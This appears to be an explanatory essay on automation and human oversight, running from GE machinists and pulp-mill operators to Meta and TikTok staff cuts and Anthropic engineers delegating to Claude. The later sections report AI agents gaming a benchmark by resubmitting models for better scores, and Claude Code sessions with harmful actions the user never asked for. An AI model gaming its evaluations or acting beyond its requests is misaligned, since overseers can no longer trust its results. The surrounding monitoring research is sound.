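Estimates of the program's value differed widely. According to figures from 1970, when the program was small, it had saved GE $190,000. In 1974 a manager estimated that it cost $800,000 a year, or roughly $13,300 for each of about 60 operators. If all of that had gone to a 16% bonus, their normal pay would have been about $83,000, several times what a machinist then earned. Either most of the $800,000 was for something else, or the estimate was wrong.

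In 1971 Don Sorenson, an employee relations manager at GE's headquarters, asked Lynn about the long-range effects of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant". A favorable article in the *Christian Science Monitor* then raised the possibility that the whole plant could run itself. When one of the Lynn managers went to headquarters to defend the program, executives confronted him with the article.

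The union wanted to extend the program to conventional machines and give everyone the full bonus. In 1974 GE announced that it would withdraw. A new plant manager let the program continue on a trial basis, but the company later ended it. According to Noble's essay, GE's explanation was that extending the program, and therefore the bonus, would cost too much. A union official who had taken part said the reason was that GE was losing control of its workforce.

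Both may be true. A bigger bonus bill was a real cost, and headquarters was clearly uneasy about who was managing the area. But GE had more than five years to find out whether the program paid for itself, and it kept using a measure that couldn't show whether it did.

### The argument over deskilling

Noble wrote soon after Harry Braverman revived Marx's analysis of factory work. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) summarizes Braverman's argument and the replies to it. Braverman held that managers break skilled work into simple steps and keep the planning for themselves, which makes workers cheaper and easier to control. Numerical control seems to fit this argument well, since the programmer plans the work and the operator carries out the plan.

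Critics thought Braverman portrayed workers as too passive. The Lynn case supports the critics, since the operators won back their pay grade and learned to manipulate the measurements. Andrew Friedman, a later theorist, distinguished "direct control", in which managers supervise closely, from "responsible autonomy", in which they allow some independence so that workers will use their initiative for the company. GE tried both approaches on the same machines at Lynn within a few years.

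Noble also found direct evidence that managers deliberately kept programming away from operators. He asked two managers at a Connecticut factory why operators couldn't write the simpler programs. They said first that operators wouldn't know what speeds to set, then that operators wouldn't understand the code. Noble pointed out that operators already set speeds on ordinary machines and read the tapes to see what the machine would do next. One manager finally admitted that they didn't want operators to write programs.

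In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows questioned how far Noble's cases could be generalized. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting metal, but said they had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. In the small shops that used most of the others, he saw the opposite of deskilling. He had a business interest in the technology, but he also knew the kind of shop Noble had studied least.

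James Fallows, reviewing Noble's book, admired its history but was less persuaded by its claim that automation almost inevitably deskills people. This is a fair criticism of the book's tone, but Noble's own evidence shows managers trying to deskill machinists and largely failing. The Society for the History of Technology later recalled the book's "distinctly polarized reception".

Maryellen Kelley's surveys of American metalworking plants in the 1980s are a better test than either man's examples because they covered many plants. She found that operators often wrote programs in small plants, while large plants with more formal rules were more likely to leave programming to specialists. Numerical control therefore did not force companies to take programming away from machinists. Union strength probably does not explain the difference, since small American plants are less often unionized. Small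 plants may not have had enough work for a full-time programmer.

### From the pulp to the screen

Machinists on numerically controlled machines could still see and hear the cutter, but pulp mill operators lost much of their direct contact with the process when computers replaced manual controls. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied several American pulp and paper mills during this change for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988).

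Experienced operators had judged the process by looking at the colour of the pulp, feeling it between their fingers and smelling it, and they could tell from the sound of a machine whether it was running properly. Much of this knowledge was difficult to put into words. After automation, they sat in a control room and read numbers from a screen.

Many operators didn't trust the numbers. If the screen showed that a valve had closed, an operator might still want to go and look, because a faulty sensor could show the same thing. This worry was reasonable, since an operator who has only the screen can't catch a bad sensor by comparing its reading with the pulp itself. Bainbridge's point about lost practice also applies, because an operator who no longer handles the pulp will gradually forget what good pulp feels like.

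Some operators gained a new skill in return. The screens showed parts of the mill that no one person could have watched at once, so operators could see how a change in one place affected another. Zuboff called the ability to reason from such data "intellective skill". Operators who acquired it could sometimes explain why the process behaved as it did, where previously they had only known what to do about it. To develop this skill, they needed training and time to explore the data.

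She also coined the word "informate" to describe how a computer that controls a process records what happens in it. A company can share that information with its operators or keep it for managers. The Lynn managers had faced a similar choice when they decided how much of the planning to hand over.

### When operators saw the costs

One of Zuboff's mills gave operators cost information that had previously belonged to managers. Operators could now see what their decisions cost the company and look for cheaper ways to run the process.

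Managers had said they wanted this, yet some grew uneasy. Part of their authority had come from knowing things operators didn't. If operators could read the costs and act on them, it was less obvious what managers were for. Zuboff thought this unease helped explain why companies often failed to make full use of what their operators could learn.

Much like professionals who resist a machine, the managers feared for their status and perhaps their jobs, and they could also give respectable reasons for caution, such as the risk that operators would cut costs at the expense of quality. Zuboff relied mainly on interviews and observation, which can show what people fear but not how often such fears stop a company from sharing information. Still, GE's foremen had reacted similarly more than a decade earlier to a problem that didn't involve screens.

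### Control rooms and tracked workers today

Control rooms have since grown larger and busier. One may now supervise a national power grid or transport network, and its operators may face thousands of alerts. They often can't walk out to inspect a valve. Experiments suggest that when automation is reliable, people and machines perform better together as the machine does more, and that human intervention can even make the results worse. This is a serious argument against preserving manual work for its own sake. But researchers have paid much less attention to how years without manual control affect an operator's thinking, which was the danger in Zuboff's mills.

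Operators' attitudes also differ between industries. Those in emergency services and public utilities seem to like new technology more than those who monitor shipping. Operators in one control room may therefore welcome a tool that those in another resist, even if it works equally well in both.

Researchers know more about how people respond when software measures their work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of Amazon warehouses, where scanners and other devices track each worker's pace. Cheon and Erickson followed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. The system's record often differed from the work people had done, and someone then had to sort out the discrepancy. Workers also developed what they called "tricks" for dealing with the system.

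Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to a game that the sociologist Michael Burawoy played as a machine operator. He and his colleagues competed to beat their production quotas, a game Burawoy called "making out". It earned them bonuses and relieved the boredom, but it also made them work harder for the company. He concluded that neither money nor pressure from managers fully explained why they cared so much about winning.

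A trick can therefore be a form of resistance and still help the employer. Cheon and Erickson distinguish active and passive mixtures of resistance and consent from resistance without any consent. They interviewed too few people to say how common each is, but the distinction is useful because two workers can meet the same target for different reasons, and a manager can't tell from a productivity score which of them has accepted the system.

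## Risk reviewers at Meta and moderators at TikTok

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and TikTok both gave software more of the work of looking for harms, and both cut the staff who had done it. Meta's reviewers checked products before launch, for example to see whether a new Instagram feature endangered children, and TikTok's moderators checked whether users' posts broke its rules. The software's mistakes are harder to see than those of GE's numerically controlled lathes, which left scrap when they ruined an engine part, because a missed harm may come to light months later or never.

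### What Meta's reviewers did

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American radio network NPR, uses internal documents and interviews to describe the reviewers' job. Before Meta launched a feature or changed an algorithm, reviewers asked whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. They debated how a change might go wrong and how someone might misuse it. Product teams could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

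Meta did this partly under regulatory pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had supervised the company since a privacy agreement in 2012. In 2019 Meta paid $5 billion for violating that agreement. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the 2019 settlement also set stricter rules for privacy controls and required independent audits every other year until 2039. Michel Protti, who became Meta's chief privacy officer for products as part of that settlement, later announced the cuts to the reviewers' jobs.

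### The questionnaire and the instant decision

In the spring of 2025, Meta introduced a new risk review process in which manual review is no longer the default. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project, and in most cases software returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those that pose new kinds of risk or whose teams want more advice.

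According to the documents Allyn and Bond obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports an average of 1,800 reviews a month, so automating 90% of them would leave about 180 for people. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods.

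Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. In his account, people write rules ahead of time and software applies them. For example, a new product might have to pass a set of rules on deleting data before it reached a final human review. If the software flagged a problem or the rules didn't cover a question, a person would take over.

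But Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would begin with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He was mostly talking about who writes the rules, whereas the reviewers worried about whether anyone would look at each project. People could write every rule without looking at most projects before launch, so his account conflicts with NPR's less than he implied.

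A good argument for rules is that software will apply them every time, while a tired reviewer may forget to ask when a product deletes its data. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI and have people check it.

The software has a weakness because it relies on the information the product team provides. Meta's rule-writers have to foresee the harms a product might cause, much as programmers of machine tools had to account in advance for the clamp that held the part. A reviewer in a meeting could ask a question that wasn't on the form. Meta sends novel cases to people as a safeguard, but a team that hasn't noticed what is new about its product may describe it as routine.

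### What the reviewers objected to

Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, made the most specific objection. He said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not evaluated mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch products. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He thought Meta could automate some of the review process, but that the quality of reviews would suffer if it automated too much.

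Meta now says privacy is a core part of its engineers' performance evaluations. If so, Krieger's objection is weaker, though how much weaker depends on whether an engineer who delays a launch over a privacy problem is rated as highly as one who launches on time.

A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, meant higher risks. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders regularly found problems in Meta's new products that the company should have taken more seriously. A current employee close to the reviews thought it "fairly irresponsible given the intention of why we exist". All three spoke anonymously, and it is unclear how many of their colleagues agreed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, went further, arguing in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025)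 that AI was unsuited to the task.

The reviewers were also losing part of their authority, or in Abbott's terms their jurisdiction, to the engineers they had been checking. EMARKETER, a market research firm, cited a report from February 2025 that privacy teams might lose their say over whether to delay launches. Engineers at AI laboratories who delegate their own work to AI are in a different position, because they can take the work back if they dislike the result.

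### The cuts and the claim of accuracy

In October 2025 Protti told the risk organisation that Meta was eliminating jobs, but did not say how many. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), relaying a New York Times report, put the number at more than 100. Most of those affected had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti wrote that moving from manual reviews to a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". He concluded that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did" (Shibu, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, 2025).

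The Week also mentioned reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing products. Slowing a dangerous product is part of a reviewer's job, so the complaint could mean the team was inefficient or that it was working properly.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a programme at Meta "with AI at its core". In most cases, Protti writes, AI does a first pass and experts double-check it. The software also scans code as engineers write it, which could catch problems earlier than a review just before launch. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Radical Compliance had earlier doubted that AI explained the cuts, which was reasonable at the time because the quoted parts of Protti's memo mentioned automation but not AI, and Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s.

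Protti's post again claims greater accuracy, but it gives no error rates or comparison with human reviewers. Meta's privacy update describes internal audits, a team that tests the company's privacy safeguards, and a board committee that receives at least quarterly briefings, including on the independent assessment of the privacy programme. Any of these might have produced useful figures, but Meta doesn't appear to have published them. In 2025 the company said language models were performing better than people in "select policy areas", but that claim was about enforcing its rules on posts, which is a different task from predicting what a new product will do.

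Auditing the software's decisions is sensible, but an audit that finds nothing wrong may prove little if serious misses are rare. Suppose the software decides 1,620 cases a month, which is 90% of 1,800, and misses a serious harm in one case out of 500, or about three a month. Auditors who recheck 5% of the decisions would look at 81 a month and come across a miss about once every six months. Even if they recognised every miss they saw, they would have a 61% chance of finding none in a whole quarter. Meta could learn more by giving old projects, including some that later caused trouble, to both the software and reviewers who don't know what happened.

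Nobody appears to have publicly traced a specific harm to one of the automated approvals. This is weak evidence that the reviewers were wrong, because outsiders can't see which launches the software approved. Meta also laid off staff in May 2026 (about 10%, according to Gergely's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*). If its products get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the automation or the layoffs were responsible.

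### The strike in Berlin

A union spoke for TikTok's moderators. Tagesspiegel (2025) reported on 26 June that the company planned to cut moderation jobs in Berlin and rely more on AI. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large job cuts, counted 150 planned cuts in the trust and safety department and 15 in TikTok Live, which dealt with people who broadcast on the platform. TikTok had about 400 employees in the city.

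*Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (Zimmermann and Davies, 2025), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that moderators checked 800 to 1,000 videos a day. That is roughly one every half minute over an eight-hour shift.

Software was to take over only part of this work. The rest would go to outside contractors, where working conditions were significantly worse, according to a statement by the union ver.di in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025). The moderators were therefore competing with cheaper workers as well as AI. They also said they had helped train the software. One of their slogans, quoted in the European Federation of Journalists' *Germany*, was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!"

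They went on strike for one day on 23 July, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews, and for four days from 23 September. The union's demands included severance pay equal to three years' salary and a 12-month notice period, according to WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025). ver.di wanted these in a collective agreement, but TikTok refused to negotiate one.

The moderators' supporters also argued that users would be less safe. *Support for the Workforce of TikTok’s Trust & Safety Department* (2025), a statement that the German research institute CAIS wrote for a strike meeting, called human expertise indispensable. But neither of those two demands would have kept a person in charge of moderation. The safety argument may still have been sincere, because a German union is generally on firmer legal ground striking for severance than striking to stop a closure.

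Under German law, TikTok could also negotiate with a works council, which employees can elect and which is separate from a union. When a company makes large cuts, it and the works council negotiate a "social plan" to soften the effects. *Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok* (Wapler, 2025), the Berlin government's reply to a Green politician's questions, explains these rules. According to Yorkshire Bylines, TikTok's Berlin staff had had a works council since October 2022, and the company said it was in talks with the council. TikTok could therefore refuse to bargain with ver.di and still meet its duty to consult its staff.

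The only account of the result is *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, an undated summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, so the details are less certain. About 150 people lost their jobs. An arbitration committee set severance of at least €17,000, rising with length of service, plus €3,000 per child, €5,000 for a disability and a bonus for anyone who agreed not to sue. Some workers whose right to live in Germany depended on their jobs got slightly longer notice. ver.di ended its campaign without a collective agreement. For someone earning €40,000 a year, the union's demand would have come to €120,000, about seven times the minimum severance.

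### London and Dublin

*Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out* (Wootton-Cane) reports London moderators' claim that TikTok announced hundreds of redundancies on 22 August 2025, a week before they were due to vote on whether to unionise. About 400 people had lost their jobs by Christmas. Antena 3's *Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet*, relaying the Guardian, reported that three of them had gone to an employment tribunal and accused TikTok of breaking the union. TikTok called the claim baseless and said the cuts were part of a global reorganisation. The timing is suspicious, but the cuts in Berlin show that TikTok was already replacing moderators elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed workers were still fighting the decision in November 2026.

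The cuts reached Dublin in the summer of 2026. *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that about 300 workers would go overall, although TikTok was also creating 320 new posts. The terms included a month's pay for every year of service. Meta was also cutting moderation. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) described layoffs of hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere.

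### What TikTok's figures leave out

TikTok has published more numbers than Meta, but they don't measure accuracy either. *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026) reports the company's claim that automated systems detected and deleted about 97% of the content TikTok removed between January and April 2026. Of the content that AI removed, 99% came down before any user reported it.

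Both percentages leave out whatever TikTok failed to remove. Suppose users post 1,000 harmful videos, software removes 485 and moderators remove 15. Software has done 97% of the removals, but half of the harmful videos are still up. If TikTok dismissed the moderators and nobody removed those 15, the automated share would rise to 100% even though moderation had got worse. The percentages also count harmless videos that the software removed by mistake.

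Former moderators said that the software often mistook fingers held in the shape of a gun for a real weapon, and stains on a wall for blood. They said it also struggled to detect coded messages written in emoji. These examples don't show how often the software failed, and moderators reviewing a video every half minute must have made plenty of mistakes too.

Automation can also spare moderators from watching some of the killings and child sexual abuse that their job exposes them to, a benefit that the machinists and pilots had less reason to want. TikTok says that AI reduced moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year. The Berlin government's reply to Wapler also listed well-trained filtering software as one way to protect moderators' mental health. A moderator could reasonably want the software to handle the worst videos and still object to losing the job.

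### Bargaining power, regulators and the cost of a missed harm

The Berlin moderators got at least some money because they had a works council and a law that required TikTok to deal with it. No union or works council appears in the published accounts of Meta's cuts. The reviewers' main outlet was talking to journalists, and some reviewers feared retaliation for it. But the moderators still had little power to change how TikTok used AI. Airlines needed their pilots' continuing help interpreting flight data, so the pilots could bargain over how managers used the data. TikTok could send the remaining moderation to contractors, and the moderators could not take back the training they had already given the software.

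Aviation regulators decide whether a smaller crew is safe before an airline can fly with one. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Meta needed the FTC's permission to automate its reviews, although the required audits may uncover problems later. European law goes further in some ways. It requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create, and the European Commission can act if they don't. Meta told staff that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU. But the Berlin government said platforms are generally free to choose who moderates their content. Although the law doesn't require it, Germany's media regulators think a person should always make the final decision on whether content is illegal.

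Pilots have a strong reason to judge a cockpit's safety correctly, because they may die if they are wrong. If Meta's software misses a danger to teenagers, the teenagers suffer first. Meta may pay later, but its $5 billion penalty equaled only about 11 days of its 2024 revenue. The reviewers could lose their jobs to automation and had little to lose personally from a missed harm, so outsiders have reason to want more than their word. The word of Meta's executives isn't enough either, because they save money and launch sooner if they believe the software is accurate.

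## Engineers and researchers who hand their work to AI

Meta's executives decided how much of the reviewers' work to give to software. Engineers and researchers at AI companies build such software and hand over their own work, usually one task at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has studied how its staff do this.

### What the staff kept

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its AI tool for writing and running software (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

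These answers are compatible, because someone who asks Claude to find a bug, checks its explanation and rewrites half of the fix has used Claude without fully delegating anything. Some respondents also took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checks, while others took it to mean that the work needed only light ones. Anthropic's questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to forecast their delegation in bands, the lowest of which was 0–20%. If the question about current work used the same bands, a person who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as one who could delegate a fifth of the job.

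Engineers and researchers handed over tasks that were tedious, self-contained or easy to check, and code they planned to throw away. They kept high-level planning, and design decisions that depended on knowing the organisation or on what they called "taste". Some of their reasons had little to do with Claude's ability. Explaining a ten-minute task to Claude could take longer than doing it, and one engineer was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was. About 44% of the work people did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed.

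Staff also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, such as small tools and long-postponed repairs, would not have been done without it, so automating that part took no work away from anyone.

The tasks people kept for themselves were already changing. Staff described planning as one of those tasks, but they were handing more of it to Claude. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code transcripts that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%.

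### The skills that supervision needs

Some staff worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", which closely resembles Bainbridge's argument about plant operators. One person worried less about losing the skills themselves than about whether they could still use AI safely without them. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, as a talented beginner might, and that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

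A senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what a good answer looked like, because they had learned to write software "the hard way". Someone at the start of a career would have to deliberately learn the same things. Bainbridge reported the same worry about the second generation of plant operators. At Anthropic, junior staff also took fewer questions to senior colleagues. They got better answers faster from Claude, but senior engineers had fewer chances to pass on what they knew.

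A few engineers solved some problems without Claude to maintain their skills. Bainbridge also recommended regular manual practice, but she wanted it built into each shift, whereas these engineers did it when they chose to.

Others weren't worried. One admitted that their skills were fading but said they no longer needed them, and another doubted that programming would ever go back to the way it was. Both may be right about writing code, but their replies don't address the worry about checking it. Nobody tested the engineers' skills, so the study is evidence of their fears but not of an actual decline in skill.

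The survey also covered only about 4% of the company, based on the staff of 3,000 reported in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Roughly half of the participants answered open invitations in internal chat channels, and the interviewers spoke to the first 53 people who responded. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may therefore have exaggerated how much its product helped them.

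### From writing code to reviewing it

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

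More code takes more time to review. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck, and a separate Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms.

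Staff were left with what they call research taste, the judgement to choose problems and recognise dead ends. Anthropic tested whether Claude could replace some of that judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

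But these were moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If those rates held generally, researchers would have to go wrong in more than about two-thirds of such moments for Claude to have the better idea more than half the time. Most researchers presumably do better than that, so the result supports asking Claude for a second opinion more than letting Claude decide.

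### Approving every step, or stepping in

An engineer can supervise an AI agent by approving each action before it happens, or can let it work and intervene when something looks wrong. Claude Code originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

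Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Both figures are for Claude Code users in general, not Anthropic's staff.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

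An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

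The two sets of results overlap almost completely. The testers blocked only six commands that the checker had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A person who clicks through every request adds very little to the checker.

The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they may have cared less than an engineer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product and had reasons to want fewer interruptions. Still, these problems would have to be large to explain a difference of 75 percentage points. A more important problem is the lack of a figure for how often the checker blocks harmless commands, which determines whether users will tolerate it.

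Many users had already stopped approving each step. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This disuse resembles that of pilots who turned off warning systems that interrupted them too often.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans for Claude Code. Its own staff already used it by default. In this mode, a software classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive or irreversible. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

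Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Auto mode turns the engineer into the kind of monitor Bainbridge described. Staff were moving toward that role before auto mode existed. In the 2025 transcripts, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 in six months, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

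Fewer requests might make people examine each one more carefully, but the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The experiment also covers only what happens within a session, so it can't show whether people who use the tool for months approve more, interrupt more or get better at choosing when to interrupt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense because the checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its own test.

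### Automated alignment researchers

Some of Anthropic's researchers have also tried to automate their own field, alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as their developers intend. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

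A later, broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave Claude agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and making claims that a source doesn't support.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After another model approved the code, the agent trained a small AI model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five standard benchmarks, and the agent used the result to plan its next attempt.

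For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't get a good score by neglecting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

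The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

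Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and random scoring error had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Some agents evidently tried to exploit this randomness. Of the 39 attempts that Chen and colleagues classed as cheating, 26 involved resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score.

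Anthropic's presentation of the results makes the agents' lead over humans look larger. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the 85% is the agents' best result, averaged over several runs, and the 20% is the average of the human proposals. Anthropic also reports there that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean that the best human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

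Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. Anthropic's staff had expected choosing a direction to be the task they would keep longest. People had still chosen the ten failures, checked the benchmarks and written the rules, so the agents were choosing a direction within a problem that humans had defined. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people decide what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

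That division depends on having something to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check. Even agents that weren't trying to sabotage the work could make systematic errors that neither they nor the humans noticed, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests partly to avoid this problem, and they accept that their results may not carry over to fuzzy tasks. Their study shows that agents can do a well-defined part of alignment research, but it gives little reason to let them judge whether the whole job is done.

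### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that this might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

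The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 people on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The next day, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave the number as 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

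"Pacing the Frontier" had support from company leaders as well as staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Unlike ALPA, which asked airlines for a third cockpit pilot they didn't want to pay for, the signers asked a government for something that at least two of their employers also wanted.

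The public comments on the statement mostly concern the danger to society, and few mention the signatories' own careers. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training Claude, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, said that he no longer wrote code and that Claude tested his ideas faster than he could. Both cited the automation of their own jobs as evidence that progress might become dangerously fast, and neither complained about losing the work.

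Some signatories were less comfortable than the executives' support suggests. On the first day, 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. They may have feared their employers or simply wanted privacy. One Google employee who gave his name worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

### Whether the staff are resisting

There is little sign here that staff refused to use AI. Their use of it rose quickly, and their resistance was mostly small and private, such as keeping an enjoyable task for themselves or practising without Claude. Some were still unhappy. In 2025, one engineer who had been programming for 25 years felt that an era was ending, and another said it felt like coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". In 2026, an employee said that on days when everything worked well, they felt that nothing they did mattered.

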